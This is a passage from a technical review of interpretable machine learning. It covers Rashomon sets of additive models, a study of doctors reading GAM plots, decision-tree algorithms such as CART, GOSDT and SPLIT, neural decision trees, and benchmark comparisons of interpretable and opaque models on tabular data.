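where the matrix $H$ describes how fast the loss rises in each direction. The solutions form an ellipsoid. It is long in directions where the loss rises slowly, and concurvity creates such directions. If a model has the curves $ax_1$ and $bx_2$ for the two weights, the prediction error depends only on $a + b$, so raising $a$ and lowering $b$ costs nothing. A small penalty on large steps keeps the ellipsoid finite. A program then adjusts its shape so that it covers as many good models, and as few bad ones, as possible.

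With this set, one can check which features of a curve all good models share. In a diabetes dataset, glucose was the most important feature in every good model. In the MIMIC-II data, Zhong and colleagues investigated a deep drop in the PFratio curve near 330. Of 10,000 models they sampled, 7,012 had a drop at the same place, and some of the others had a jump upwards. Only about one patient in 8,000 fell into that range, so even a huge change there barely affected the loss. (This is presumably not the dip from missing values, because most patients share the value 332.)

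The expert can also ask for a particular shape. Zhong and colleagues took 0.04 seconds to find a model in which the blood pressure curve only falls, without the jump in the original curve. If no good model has the requested shape, the program returns the closest one that does fit the data, a safeguard that editing a curve by hand lacks. However, each ellipsoid covers only one of the very many ways to divide the features into ranges, and Zhong and colleagues leave open how a person could take in so many possibilities.

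### How doctors judged the curves

Offering experts a choice is useful only if they can read the curves and judge which are plausible. Hegselmann and colleagues tested this with 12 doctors at University Hospital Münster in Germany. They trained a GA2M to predict deaths in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. They limited the model to 34 features and 34 pairs of features to keep the review manageable. Its AUC was 0.850, compared with 0.872 for a GA2M with 714 features.

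The doctors watched a ten-minute video and then examined four curves and four surfaces. The researchers had chosen half of these because they agreed with medical knowledge and half because they contradicted it. Each doctor judged 30 yes-or-no statements, for example whether a breathing rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. They got 83% right, where guessing would give 50%. Specialists got 89% and junior doctors 78%. The typical doctor felt "certain" of having understood the plots, which was somewhat overconfident given the error rate.

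The doctors hardly agreed on which curves and surfaces to keep in the model, scoring 0.01 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement because the question was open to interpretation. Some doctors kept most of the plots and would have treated the predictions with caution, while others kept only what matched their medical knowledge. This was a small study at one hospital, and nobody asked the doctors to choose between alternative models. Still, it suggests that the model an expert picks from a Rashomon set could depend heavily on who the expert is.

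Several doctors complained about risks that fluctuated with small changes in a feature, as Koike does about irregular surfaces. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, a study with 57 participants and 144 plots, Kruschel, Bohlen and Rosenberger (2024) used the number of peaks and troughs in a curve to predict how much mental effort people said it required.

### Explanations that are hard to compute

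Some questions about a model are hard to answer even for someone who reads every curve correctly, because the answer depends on many curves at once. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies how long a computer needs to answer several such questions. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the model's decision, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that could reverse the decision if their values changed. Smaller sets are more useful in both cases.

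Suppose a model flags a patient as high-risk when the total score is above zero, and the constant is −1:

| Feature | This patient | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Breathing rate | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Temperature | +0.2 | −0.3 |

The patient's total is 2.7. If we keep the age and set every other feature to the value where its curve is lowest, the total is still 0.2, so age alone is a sufficient reason for the prediction. If we change only the age, the total can fall to −0.3, so age alone is also a contrastive explanation. With more features, a program ranks them by how far each could lower the total and adds them to the sufficient reason in that order until they guarantee the prediction. This is fast once the program has the lowest point of every curve.

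A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution when one adds the features in every possible order. For the score of a GAM with independent features, it is the height of the centred curve, so one can read it off the plot. Shapley values for the yes-or-no decision are harder to find, because the effect of one feature depends on how close the others have brought the score to zero. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether a feature is redundant, meaning that it cannot change the decision for any patient.

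In the table, "easy" means the time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. "Hard" means no algorithm can guarantee this under standard assumptions.

| Question | Few possible values per feature | Continuous features, splines | Continuous features, NAM or EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest contrastive explanation | Easy | Easy | Hard |
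| Shapley values of the score | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Shapley values of the decision | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Is a feature redundant? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

The hardness results concern the worst case, which Bassan and colleagues point out is often avoidable. Dividing each feature into a limited number of ranges, as many GAM programs already do, moves a model into the first column. Rounding its coefficients as well makes the Shapley values of the decision practical to compute.

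These calculations explain the model but do not resolve the ambiguity in its curves. In the model with the curves $-3x_1$ and $5x_2$, a patient whose rescaled weight is 1 gets Shapley values of −3 for kilograms and 5 for pounds. The usual formula also assumes that the features are independent, but two records of the same weight are not.

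## Decision trees and their neural versions

A decision tree sorts cases into groups with a series of yes-or-no tests and gives every case in a group the same prediction. To score a patient, one starts at the first test (the root), follows the branch that matches the patient, and continues until a branch ends in a leaf, which holds the prediction. Here is an invented tree for 100 pneumonia patients, 20 of whom died:

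| Path | Patients | Died | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate below 30 | 60 | 4 | 7% |
| Breathing rate 30 or more, under 70 years old | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Breathing rate 30 or more, 70 or older | 20 | 13 | 65% |

A reader can understand a tree's prediction by following the path from the root to a leaf. An 82-year-old who breathes 40 times a minute gets a risk of 65%, and the prediction depends only on those two facts. For a single case, this explanation is more complete than the readmission model's short lists, which left out most of the terms. But the effect of a single feature is harder to see in a large tree. A GAM shows the whole effect of age in one plot, while a large tree may test age in dozens of places, each time under different conditions.

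A path can also include tests that made no difference. A tree for "A or B" tests A first, and tests B only if A is false. If A is false and B is true, the path lists both facts, although B alone is enough to make the outcome true. Izza and colleagues (2022) developed a way to remove redundant tests from explanations.

### Growing a tree one test at a time

The classic method is CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. CART tries every feature and every threshold, and keeps the test that makes the outcomes within each of the two groups as uniform as possible. A common measure is the Gini impurity. If a share $p$ of a group died, its impurity is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0 if everyone had the same outcome and 0.5 if half died.

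The 100 patients start with an impurity of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Testing the breathing rate splits them into 40 fast breathers with 16 deaths (impurity 0.48) and 60 others with 4 deaths (0.12). The average impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.27. Suppose 15 of the 50 patients aged 70 or over died, and 5 of the 50 younger ones. Testing age first would then give an average of 0.30, so CART tests the breathing rate first. It then repeats the search within each group. Among the 40 fast breathers, testing age lowers the impurity from 0.48 to 0.36. Among the other 60, two patients died in each age group of 30, so testing age doesn't lower the impurity and the branch ends. This tree uses age only for patients who breathe fast, which is an interaction between age and breathing rate.

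Gini impurity can measure progress even when a test doesn't reduce the number of errors. Most patients in both groups created by the first test survived, so a tree that predicts the most common outcome in each group still gets all 20 deaths wrong. The second test reduces the errors to 14.

CART is greedy, meaning it picks the best test for the current split and never changes it later. It usually stops splitting when the groups become too small, and may prune weak branches afterwards.

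### Exclusive-or and weighted sums

A tree needs only four leaves to represent exclusive-or, which no GAM can represent. But a greedy program may not find that tree, because neither feature lowers the impurity when tested first. The program stops at the root if it requires an improvement, and otherwise may split on an irrelevant feature that looks slightly better by chance. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, prove that for any depth limit, there are data on which a greedy tree is barely better than guessing while another tree within the same limit is almost perfect.

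A decision tree can need exponentially many leaves to represent a weighted sum, while an additive model needs only one weight per feature. Suppose ten yes-or-no features have the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. Every combination of features has a different total, from 0 to 1,023. Each leaf outputs only one number, so a tree needs 1,024 leaves to compute the sum exactly, while an additive model needs ten weights. In general, a tree needs $2^d$ leaves for a weighted sum of $d$ yes-or-no features if every combination has a different total.

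A decision tree can need many leaves even if it only has to output yes or no, as with a majority vote of 11 features. When the vote is six to five, the path has to test all six features on the winning side, because changing any one of them would reverse the result. There are 462 ways to choose those six, and each needs its own leaf. The same is true of majorities for "no", so the tree needs 924 leaves in total. A scorecard can compute the same vote by adding up 11 points.

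The two kinds of model therefore have different limits. A GAM cannot represent exclusive-or at any size, while a tree can represent any function of yes-or-no features if it may grow large enough. Large trees are hard to read, and they also need a lot of data. With 10,000 patients and 1,024 leaves, each prediction rests on about ten patients, whereas every patient helps to estimate the age curve of a GAM. (CALM, the additive model whose curves depend on conditions, uses small trees to choose between curves and so avoids part of both problems.)

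### Optimal sparse trees

If greedy choices can go wrong, one can instead search for the best tree as a whole. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, define the best tree as the one with the lowest value of

$$R = \text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}$$

on the training data. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases. In the pneumonia example, predicting survival for everyone gives 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21. Testing only the breathing rate gives 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22, which is worse, and the full tree with three leaves gives 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17. A greedy program that judged each test by this formula would stop before the first test and miss the better tree.

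Finding the optimal tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. GOSDT, a program by Lin and colleagues, relies on ruling out most trees without examining them. Suppose the best tree so far scores 0.17, and GOSDT is considering a partial tree with three leaves that it won't split further. If those leaves already misclassify 15 of the 100 patients, every way of completing the tree scores at least 0.15 for the errors plus 0.03 for the leaves, or 0.18, so the program can discard them all. Patients with identical features but different outcomes also help rule out trees, because any tree must misclassify some of them.

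GOSDT also saves time by reusing its results for groups it has already solved. If the fast breathers in a dataset are exactly the patients with low oxygen levels, testing either feature gives the same group of patients, and GOSDT solves the rest of the problem for that group only once. An earlier program, DL8.5, identified a group by the tests that led to it rather than by the patients in it, so it would solve the same problem twice.

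When the search finishes, GOSDT has proved that no tree scores better on the training data. If someone stops it early, it reports how far from optimal its tree could be. On Monk 2, a classic test problem, Rudin and colleagues show that CART grew a tree with 16 leaves, while GOSDT found one with nine. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019), which describes GOSDT's predecessor, says it is important to penalise leaves directly, because a rival program that always built complete trees of a fixed depth often included useless tests. Optimal trees are usually only modestly more accurate than greedy ones. Two studies that Babbar and colleagues cite found an average gap of 1 to 2 percentage points, though one of them found a gap of 10 points on some datasets.

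The main limits are the number of features and the depth of the tree. A continuous feature counts as many yes-or-no features, one for each possible threshold. With 100 yes-or-no features and a depth of five, the worst case involves about $200^5$, or 320 billion, subproblems. Lin and colleagues say that GOSDT handles tens of thousands of cases easily but works best with a small or medium number of features. Some older programs saved time by considering a threshold only if the cases on either side of it had different outcomes. Lin and colleagues constructed data on which this shortcut lowers the best possible accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. The method in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses a set of boosted trees as a guide instead. On two datasets it reached about the same accuracy as a commercial optimiser, but sooner.

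Babbar and colleagues give up the guarantee of optimality for speed. Their program, SPLIT, searches thoroughly over the top levels of the tree, where mistakes do the most damage, and initially uses greedy splits below. It then replaces the greedy lower parts with small optimal trees. Because SPLIT evaluates the first test together with the tree beneath it, it can detect exclusive-or. For trees of depth five on bicycle rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000. Babbar and colleagues left GOSDT out of the comparison at depth six because it took too long.

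A tree of depth five has at most 32 leaves, so people who want a tree they can read may not need one much deeper. But an optimal tree is one of many good ones. On a set of credit applications, Babbar and colleagues' program for listing near-optimal trees returned 542 trees, of which at least 528 scored within 0.01 of the optimum. Each tree shows exactly how it reaches its predictions, but another may reach the same prediction through different tests.

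### A soft tree trained on a network's outputs

Trees do badly on images because testing one pixel's brightness gives very little information. Seet and colleagues say trees cannot match neural networks on images and language because they rely on single features. An obvious remedy is to let each node compute a richer function. Seet and colleagues note that some neural trees already beat boosted trees on tabular data, but lose interpretability. They also imagine a tree that can choose from a large library of functions at each node and is penalized for complicated ones, but they expect it to be far too slow to train.

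Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, put a single neural unit at each node. It takes a weighted sum of all the pixels and converts it into a probability of going right:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x \cdot w_i + b_i)}}$$

Here $x$ is the vector of pixels, $w_i$ the node's weights (its filter) and $b_i$ a constant. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. If the root sends an image right with probability 0.9 and the next node sends it right to a leaf with probability 0.8, the probability of reaching that leaf is 0.72. Each leaf has a fixed set of class probabilities, and the tree outputs those of the most probable leaf.

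Because routing is gradual, gradient descent can train all the nodes at once. Frosst and Hinton choose the size of the tree in advance and add a penalty that encourages each node to use both branches. Otherwise some nodes send almost everything one way and stop learning. They train the tree on targets that combine the correct labels with the outputs of an ordinary neural network, a technique called distillation. For a badly written 3, the network might give the digit 8 a probability of 20%, which carries more information than the label "3" alone.

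On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth eight reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the labels and 96.76% with distillation. The network reached 99.21%, so the distilled tree made about four times as many errors. On a dataset of letters described by numerical attributes, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, while the networks that supplied the targets reached 95.9% as a group.

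In exchange, the tree has no hidden layers. A reader can view each filter as an image and follow a prediction through at most eight filters to a leaf. The tree makes the final predictions without the network, so the explanation is faithful to the tree but does not describe the network. The filters are harder to read than the tests in an ordinary decision tree. Each has 784 weights on MNIST, and filters near the root have to separate mixtures of several digits.

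Distilling a network into an ordinary decision tree is also computationally hard, even when a program can query the network on inputs of its choice. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents a faster method that also uses the network's internal values. It assumes that these values represent the paths of a suitable tree in a simple linear form, which may not be true of an ordinary image classifier.

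### Neural-backed decision trees

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap et al., 2020) keeps the neural network and replaces only its last layer with a decision tree. That layer normally uses one list of weights per class to compute that class's score from the features that the earlier layers produce. Wan and colleagues group classes with similar weights, then group the groups, until they have a tree with one class at each leaf. Each inner node's weights are the average of the weights of the classes below it. At each node, the scores of the branches determine their probabilities.

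Suppose the scores are 4 for cat, 2 for dog, 1 for car and 0 for truck. The node above cat and dog scores 3, and the one above car and truck scores 0.5. The branch to cat and dog has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2.5})$, or 92%, and cat has a probability of 88% within that branch. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 81% for cat. An ordinary final layer would give 83%.

As in this example, Wan and colleagues' program computes the tree's probabilities from the network's ordinary class scores. The readable part is a hierarchical arrangement of those scores. "Animal, then cat" is an order for reading the output, and the network doesn't first determine that the image shows an animal. The part of the network that turns pixels into features is as opaque as before.

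Without further training, the arrangement costs a lot of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, it reduced the accuracy of ResNet18, a common convolutional network, from 75.9% to 61.9%. Wan and colleagues therefore train the network with an additional error term for the tree's probabilities. The table shows the results for ResNet18 and a larger network, WideResNet, on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes:

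| Network and data | Ordinary network | Trained for the tree, ordinary last layer | Tree, most probable leaf | Tree, one branch at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 75.9% | 77.0% | 77.1% | 74.3% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.1% | 82.9% | 83.0% | 82.2% |
| ResNet18, TinyImageNet | 64.1% | 66.6% | 64.2% | 61.6% |
| WideResNet, TinyImageNet | 67.7% | 68.5% | 67.7% | 64.4% |

Wan and colleagues emphasise the comparison with the ordinary network, which the tree matches or beats. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the tree reached 76.6% accuracy, within 0.6 points of the network. But the second column of results shows that the improvement comes from the training. With the same training, the ordinary last layer does about as well as the tree on CIFAR-100 and better on TinyImageNet, by 2.3 points for ResNet18.

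The last column gives the accuracy when the program follows the more probable branch at each node, as in a classical tree. It is lower because an early mistake cannot be corrected. The other method compares all the leaves and picks the one with the highest probability. Suppose the root gives vehicles 55% and animals 45%, cars and trucks are equally likely among vehicles, and cat has 90% among animals. The method picks cat, at 40.5%, over car and truck, at 27.5% each, even though vehicles had the higher probability at the root. The path to "cat" then explains only part of the decision, because a reader also needs to know why the other leaves had lower probabilities.

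Wan and colleagues also tested whether the paths help people. Participants saw three images with explanations and had to pick the one the model had misclassified. They were right in 237 of 600 responses with the tree's paths and in 87 of 600 with heat maps of important pixels, a result the paper describes as nearly three times better. Random guessing should give about 200, so the paths were only somewhat better than guessing and the heat maps were misleading.

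In another study, people classified very blurry images with the help of two conflicting predictions, one from the tree and one from an ordinary network. Each model was right 30% of the time, but people agreed with the tree in 312 responses and with the network in 167. Wan and colleagues interpret this as improved trust, but it could equally be a warning, because the tree's decision paths made its predictions more persuasive without making them more accurate.

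### ProtoTree

In 2021, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, proposed a tree whose tests refer to parts of an image. The first part of a ProtoTree is a convolutional network that turns the image into a 7-by-7 grid of cells, each with a list of numbers (256 of them in the model for birds). Each node of the tree has a prototype, which is a list of the same length. The program finds the cell closest to the prototype and sends the image right with probability

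$$p = e^{-\text{distance}}$$

A distance of 0.2 from the prototype gives an 82% probability of going right, and a distance of 2 gives 14%. Going right means that part of the image resembles the prototype. As in Frosst and Hinton's tree, every image reaches every leaf with some probability during training, and gradient descent adjusts the network and the prototypes together. A separate rule updates the class probabilities in the leaves.

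After training, three steps make the tree readable:

1. Remove the leaves that give all classes nearly the same probability, along with tests that are no longer needed. For 200 bird species, this reduces 511 prototypes to about 202.
2. Replace each prototype with the numbers of the closest cell in any training image, so that one can show the corresponding patch of that image.
3. Follow one branch at each node instead of all of them.

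The first two steps hardly changed the accuracy on birds, and the third lowered it only from 82.20% to 82.07%. A prediction then takes about eight tests on average, and never more than nine. An earlier model, ProtoPNet, compares the image with 2,000 prototypes, multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species. It is in effect an additive model over prototypes, with more terms than anyone is likely to read.

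ProtoTree was more accurate than ProtoPNet on birds (82.2% against 79.2%) and slightly more accurate on 196 types of car (86.6% against 86.1%). Part of the lead on birds may come from the underlying network, because Nauta and colleagues used ResNet50, pretrained for the bird task on photographs of plants and animals, while the ProtoPNet results used the smaller ResNet34.

The loss of accuracy relative to an ordinary network is harder to judge, because the paper gives no result for a plain ResNet50 trained in the same way. Less interpretable specialised models reached 85.8% to 87.5% on birds and about 93.7% on cars, so a single ProtoTree was roughly 4 to 5 points behind on birds and 7 on cars. Averaging five trees raised accuracy to 87.2% on birds and 91.5% on cars, but a reader then has to follow up to 45 tests for each bird prediction.

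Readers could now follow the path and see which prototypes were chosen, but not why two patches counted as similar, because the network that converts patches into numbers was still opaque. The displayed rectangle can also be misleading, since a cell's receptive field may cover much more of the image than the rectangle does.

### Do the names fit?

In a tree for tabular data, a test such as "age 70 or older" can be understood as written, whereas the tests in neural trees are numerical and people describe them in words afterwards. Frosst and Hinton looked at the root filter of a tree trained on the board game Connect 4 and concluded that it separates games with pieces at the edges from games with pieces in the centre. The picture of the filter makes this plausible, but they don't report checking it. Their reading of a node near the leaves of the MNIST tree has better support, because only 3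 and 8 remain possible there and the filter responds to the two strokes that would close a 3 into an 8.

Wan and colleagues name nodes using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. If the classes below a node are cat and dog, the node is named after their closest shared category, "mammal". The name describes those classes, but the node may separate them in some other way. In *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020), a less technical account, they acknowledge that only some of the nodes in the ImageNet tree get a name.

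They do test some of the names. They show the model images of classes that it never saw in training, and check how often the node sends them to the correct side. For a WideResNet tree trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the "animal or vehicle" node sorted 80% to 95% of such images correctly. The results for a ResNet18 tree were weaker:

| Node | Sorted correctly by the tree | Ordinary network |
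|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle or craft | 77.8% | 69.3% |
| Animal or vehicle | 74.8% | 66.1% |
| Carnivore or ungulate (hoofed animal) | 67.8% | 51.4% |
| Placental or other vertebrate | 54.9% | 45.5% |

The last name has very little support, since random guessing would get about half the images right. The comparison with the ordinary network also seems to favour the tree, because the node had only two options, while the network could choose a class that belongs to neither side.

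Results for individual classes show that a node may respond to features a person would not expect from its label. The model sent 88% of seashore pictures to a branch of vehicles, mostly classifying them as ships, presumably because of the water. It also classified 90% of teddy bears as animals.

Taking the whole hierarchy from WordNet would avoid some of this, because every group of classes would have a proper name. With ResNet18, the WordNet hierarchy gave 74.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 60.3% on TinyImageNet, 3 to 4 points below the hierarchy based on the network's weights. However, the name would describe only the group of classes, so one would still have to test what the node responds to.

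A ProtoTree shows an image patch instead of a word, so the reader has to work out which feature the patch represents. A patch with a red chest could match other images because of its colour, its texture or the shape of the bird. Nauta and colleagues found that the similarity the model computes can differ from what people perceive, and that it was not always clear why the model matched an image to a prototype. Prototypes near the root, which affect the most predictions, were sometimes the hardest to interpret. The researchers judged that most prototypes make sense by looking at the trees. They suggest adding information on whether colour or shape matters most.

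Some prototypes are easy to recognise but wrong. One node distinguishes the gray catbird from the black tern by a green leaf in the background, because the terns in the training images usually have sky or water around them. As with the asthma term, the display lets a person spot the problem. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the person could replace the prototype with a hand-picked patch of the bird. But the same opaque network would turn the new patch into numbers, so the person would still need to test which images it matches.

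## How accurate interpretable models are on tabular data

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models have to be less accurate than opaque ones, at least on structured data with meaningful features. Other researchers find that opaque models are still more accurate, though often only slightly. Both sides have good evidence, partly because they compare different models on different datasets.

### The argument from many good models

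Rudin argues that if a dataset allows many models with nearly the best possible accuracy, at least one of them will often be interpretable. Noisy outcomes make this more likely. For example, whether a patient dies depends on many things missing from the records, so many different models have nearly the same error. She also argues that people who can read a model notice and fix problems in the data, which can improve accuracy more than switching algorithms would. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because they hold the data fixed.

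The argument makes a good interpretable model likely but doesn't guarantee one. If the outcome is a noiseless exclusive-or, no GAM comes close to the best accuracy. Counting near-optimal models doesn't show that a good interpretable model exists either, because people usually count them within an interpretable class. Babbar and colleagues found at least 528 credit trees that score close to the best small tree, but a boosted ensemble might still beat all of them.

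### Measured gaps

An old result supports Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand's finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on the UCI datasets, a widely used public collection. The missing 10% can still matter. If always guessing the most common outcome is wrong 30% of the time and a complex model is wrong 10% of the time, a simple model that achieves 90% of this reduction is wrong 12% of the time, a fifth more often than the complex one.

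Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, used 20 datasets to compare seven types of GAM with two other interpretable models (linear or logistic regression and single decision trees) and five opaque ones (random forests, XGBoost, the similar program CatBoost, and two neural networks). After 68,500 training runs to find good settings, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. This refutes the view that only opaque models can be accurate, but interpretable models could still be slightly less accurate on average. They also rated the models on properties such as sparsity and smoothness. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the EBM and the IGANN (a GAM made of neural networks) were among the GAMs that no other GAM beat on both accuracy and interpretability.

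*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviews 143 papers with 430 datasets and finds that neither generalised additive models (GAMs) nor neural networks consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more cases and more features, but their advantage shrank over time. However, boosted trees are often more accurate than neural networks on tabular data, so these results are only limited evidence that GAMs can match the best opaque models.

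The comparison by Zhao and Welsch (2026), in *FlagGAM*, is a better test of whether a small gap persists. They divided each of six datasets into training and test cases 1,000 times and averaged the AUCs:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | EBM without pairs | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.836 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.992 |
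| Heart disease | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.891 | 0.908 |
| German credit | 0.758 | 0.792 | 0.785 | 0.815 |
| Adult income | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.928 |
| Bank marketing | 0.784 | 0.807 | 0.811 | 0.821 |

The EBM scores lower than XGBoost on all six datasets, by just over 0.01 on average, so it misranks about one more pair of cases in every hundred. It closes about two thirds of the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost, and it beats the random forest on four datasets. With so many repetitions, chance differences between the data splits can't explain the gap to XGBoost, but the lack of pair terms and the settings might each explain some of it. In Koike's comparison of BAM with other models, the EBM without pair terms matched XGBoost on the Adult data, both scoring 0.928.

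*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) reports that the EBM had a small but statistically significant lead over XGBoost in predicting the size of claims. Adding pairs lowered the EBM's RMSE only from 2,010 to 2,004. The cost of an accident presumably depends mostly on things that insurers don't know in advance, so this is the kind of noisy problem where Rudin's argument should hold. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) also describes the EBM as comparable to or slightly better than XGBoost on insurance data.

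The results were less favourable to interpretable models on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks, where Johansson and colleagues compared decision trees and rule lists with opaque ensembles. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), they found that the ensembles were more accurate but that the penalty for choosing an interpretable model was limited.

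Single decision trees usually lose more accuracy than GAMs do. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, a single tree scored below XGBoost on all six datasets, by 0.03 to 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the original NAM comparison, a tree did worse than even linear or logistic regression on three of four datasets. An average over "interpretable models" therefore mixes very small losses with large ones.

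The best interpretable model also varies. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 methods, none of them opaque, on 216 datasets. On the 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, usually performed best. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the methods had no stable ranking, and the properties of a dataset did not help predict which would do best. An analyst with a yes-or-no outcome therefore has to try several methods.

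### A spline model on 300 datasets

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a GA2M on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tabular datasets that includes results for about 30 other models. Their model learns splines for each feature at three levels of detail, with 4, 16 and 64 points where the curve can bend. It represents the interaction of two features by multiplying their splines. Adding these products to the single-feature terms lets the model represent exclusive-or, for example, which equals $a + b - 2ab$.

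The model came 11th of 29 on the 100 regression datasets and 7th of 32 on both the 120 two-class and the 80 multi-class datasets. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe all three results as in the top third, though 11th of 29 is just outside it. However, they used the same settings for every dataset, while many of the competing models had been extensively tuned. Ranks also don't show the size of the differences. On average, the model was only slightly better than an ordinary neural network, but its spread of results was similar to that of the leading models.

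These results depend on the feature pairs, since a version with only single-feature curves did worse on every dataset where Dimitriadis and colleagues tried it. Their model includes every pair, so for the pneumonia data it would have 1,035 surfaces instead of ten. A penalty on large weights can shrink some of these surfaces, but the researchers don't report how many a reader could safely ignore.

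Each surface still shows exactly what it adds to the score, so the model remains readable in parts. But a person probably couldn't review 1,035 heat maps, or spot a pattern like the asthma effect if it were spread over the 45 surfaces that involve asthma. Dimitriadis and colleagues show plots for four datasets and judge that the trends make sense. They also found that some curves and surfaces had a lot of structure in regions with no data. The model may well be readable with a handful of features, but its high rank over all 300 datasets is not evidence that a model people can review would do as well.

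### Predicting where there are no training cases

Dimitriadis and colleagues wanted to know whether the structure in those empty regions was useful. They compared their model with LightGBM, another program for boosted trees, on test cases from regions that the training data did not cover. They used datasets with numerical features and outcomes, and created the test sets as follows:

1. Mark out a connected region inside the data. Use the cases in it for testing and the rest for training.
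2. Train a simple model on the cases outside the region, and measure its $R^2$ on the cases inside.
3. Let a search program change the region to make this $R^2$ as low as possible, and save every region that lowers it.
4. Use the regions with the lowest values of $R^2$ for the comparison.

On the treasury dataset, the spline model's $R^2$ fell from 0.995 on ordinary test cases to 0.904 on the new ones, while LightGBM's fell from 0.992 to −0.275. A negative $R^2$ means the model does worse than always guessing the average outcome. Over 22 datasets, LightGBM's $R^2$ fell by 0.247 more than the spline model's on average (p = 0.006). The spline model had the smaller drop on 18 of them.

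The procedure produced test sets for 40 datasets, and Dimitriadis and colleagues left out 18 of them. On 12 of the 18, neither model had an $R^2$ above zero in the new region. On three others, neither reached 0.5 even on ordinary test cases, and on the last three, both stayed above 0.9.

The first of these rules removed the spline model's worst failures. On cpu-act and cpu-small, two datasets about computer activity, its $R^2$ fell to −111 and −232, compared with about −5.5 for LightGBM. An $R^2$ of −111 means the squared error is 112 times that of always guessing the average. Including these two datasets changes the mean difference from 0.247 in favour of the spline model to 13.6 in favour of LightGBM. The new mean is a poor measure of typical performance, but anyone who plans to use the model on unfamiliar cases needs to know about these failures.

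The spline model's largest advantage, a difference of 2.117, comes from a dataset of laptop prices. Both models have a negative $R^2$ on it in the paper's full results, so the same rule should have removed it too. Without this dataset, the mean difference is 0.158.

The choice of simple model in the second step probably matters as well. For most datasets, Dimitriadis and colleagues used nearest neighbours, which predicts the average outcome of the most similar training cases. They expected this to bias the comparison least. But LightGBM also relies on nearby cases, since each leaf of a tree predicts a constant, so regions that defeat nearest neighbours may be especially hard for LightGBM. The spline model's average advantage was 0.31 on the 16 datasets where they used nearest neighbours and 0.07 on the six where they used support vector regression, which typically fits a smoother function.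 (Six datasets are too few to be sure of the difference.)

The experiment also can't show whether the advantage comes from additivity or from smooth curves. An EBM is additive too, but its curves consist of steps, so it might do no better than LightGBM in an empty region.

### Tabular foundation models

In 2025 and 2026, the opaque models improved. TabPFN, the network from which TabDistill gets its interactions, takes in the training cases and the new cases together and predicts the outcomes of the new cases in one pass, without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning.

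The first TabPFN, from 2022, could handle up to 1,000 training cases. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) reports that in 2025, TabPFNv2 handled 10,000 cases, TabPFN-2.5 handled 50,000, and a similar model called TabICL handled 500,000. TabPFN-2.5 matched complex ensembles that took four hours to tune.

Newer tabular foundation models appear to beat boosted trees on many standard datasets. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, from the newsletter Mindful Modeler, reports a win rate of about 83% for them on TabBench V2, a company's benchmark of classification tasks. The benchmark's test cases come from the same distribution as its training cases, so it doesn't measure how models perform on data unlike their training data. In a benchmark by the industry analyst AIMultiple, the best foundation model had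 an average AUC of 0.855 on medium-sized datasets with mixed feature types, and the best boosted trees had 0.834.

If that lead of about 0.02 is typical, and an EBM is about 0.01 behind XGBoost, EBMs may now trail the best opaque models by about 0.03. This is a rough guess, because the two figures come from different datasets. But Kruschel and colleagues' comparison had no tabular foundation model among its five opaque models, so its conclusion may not hold against the newest ones.

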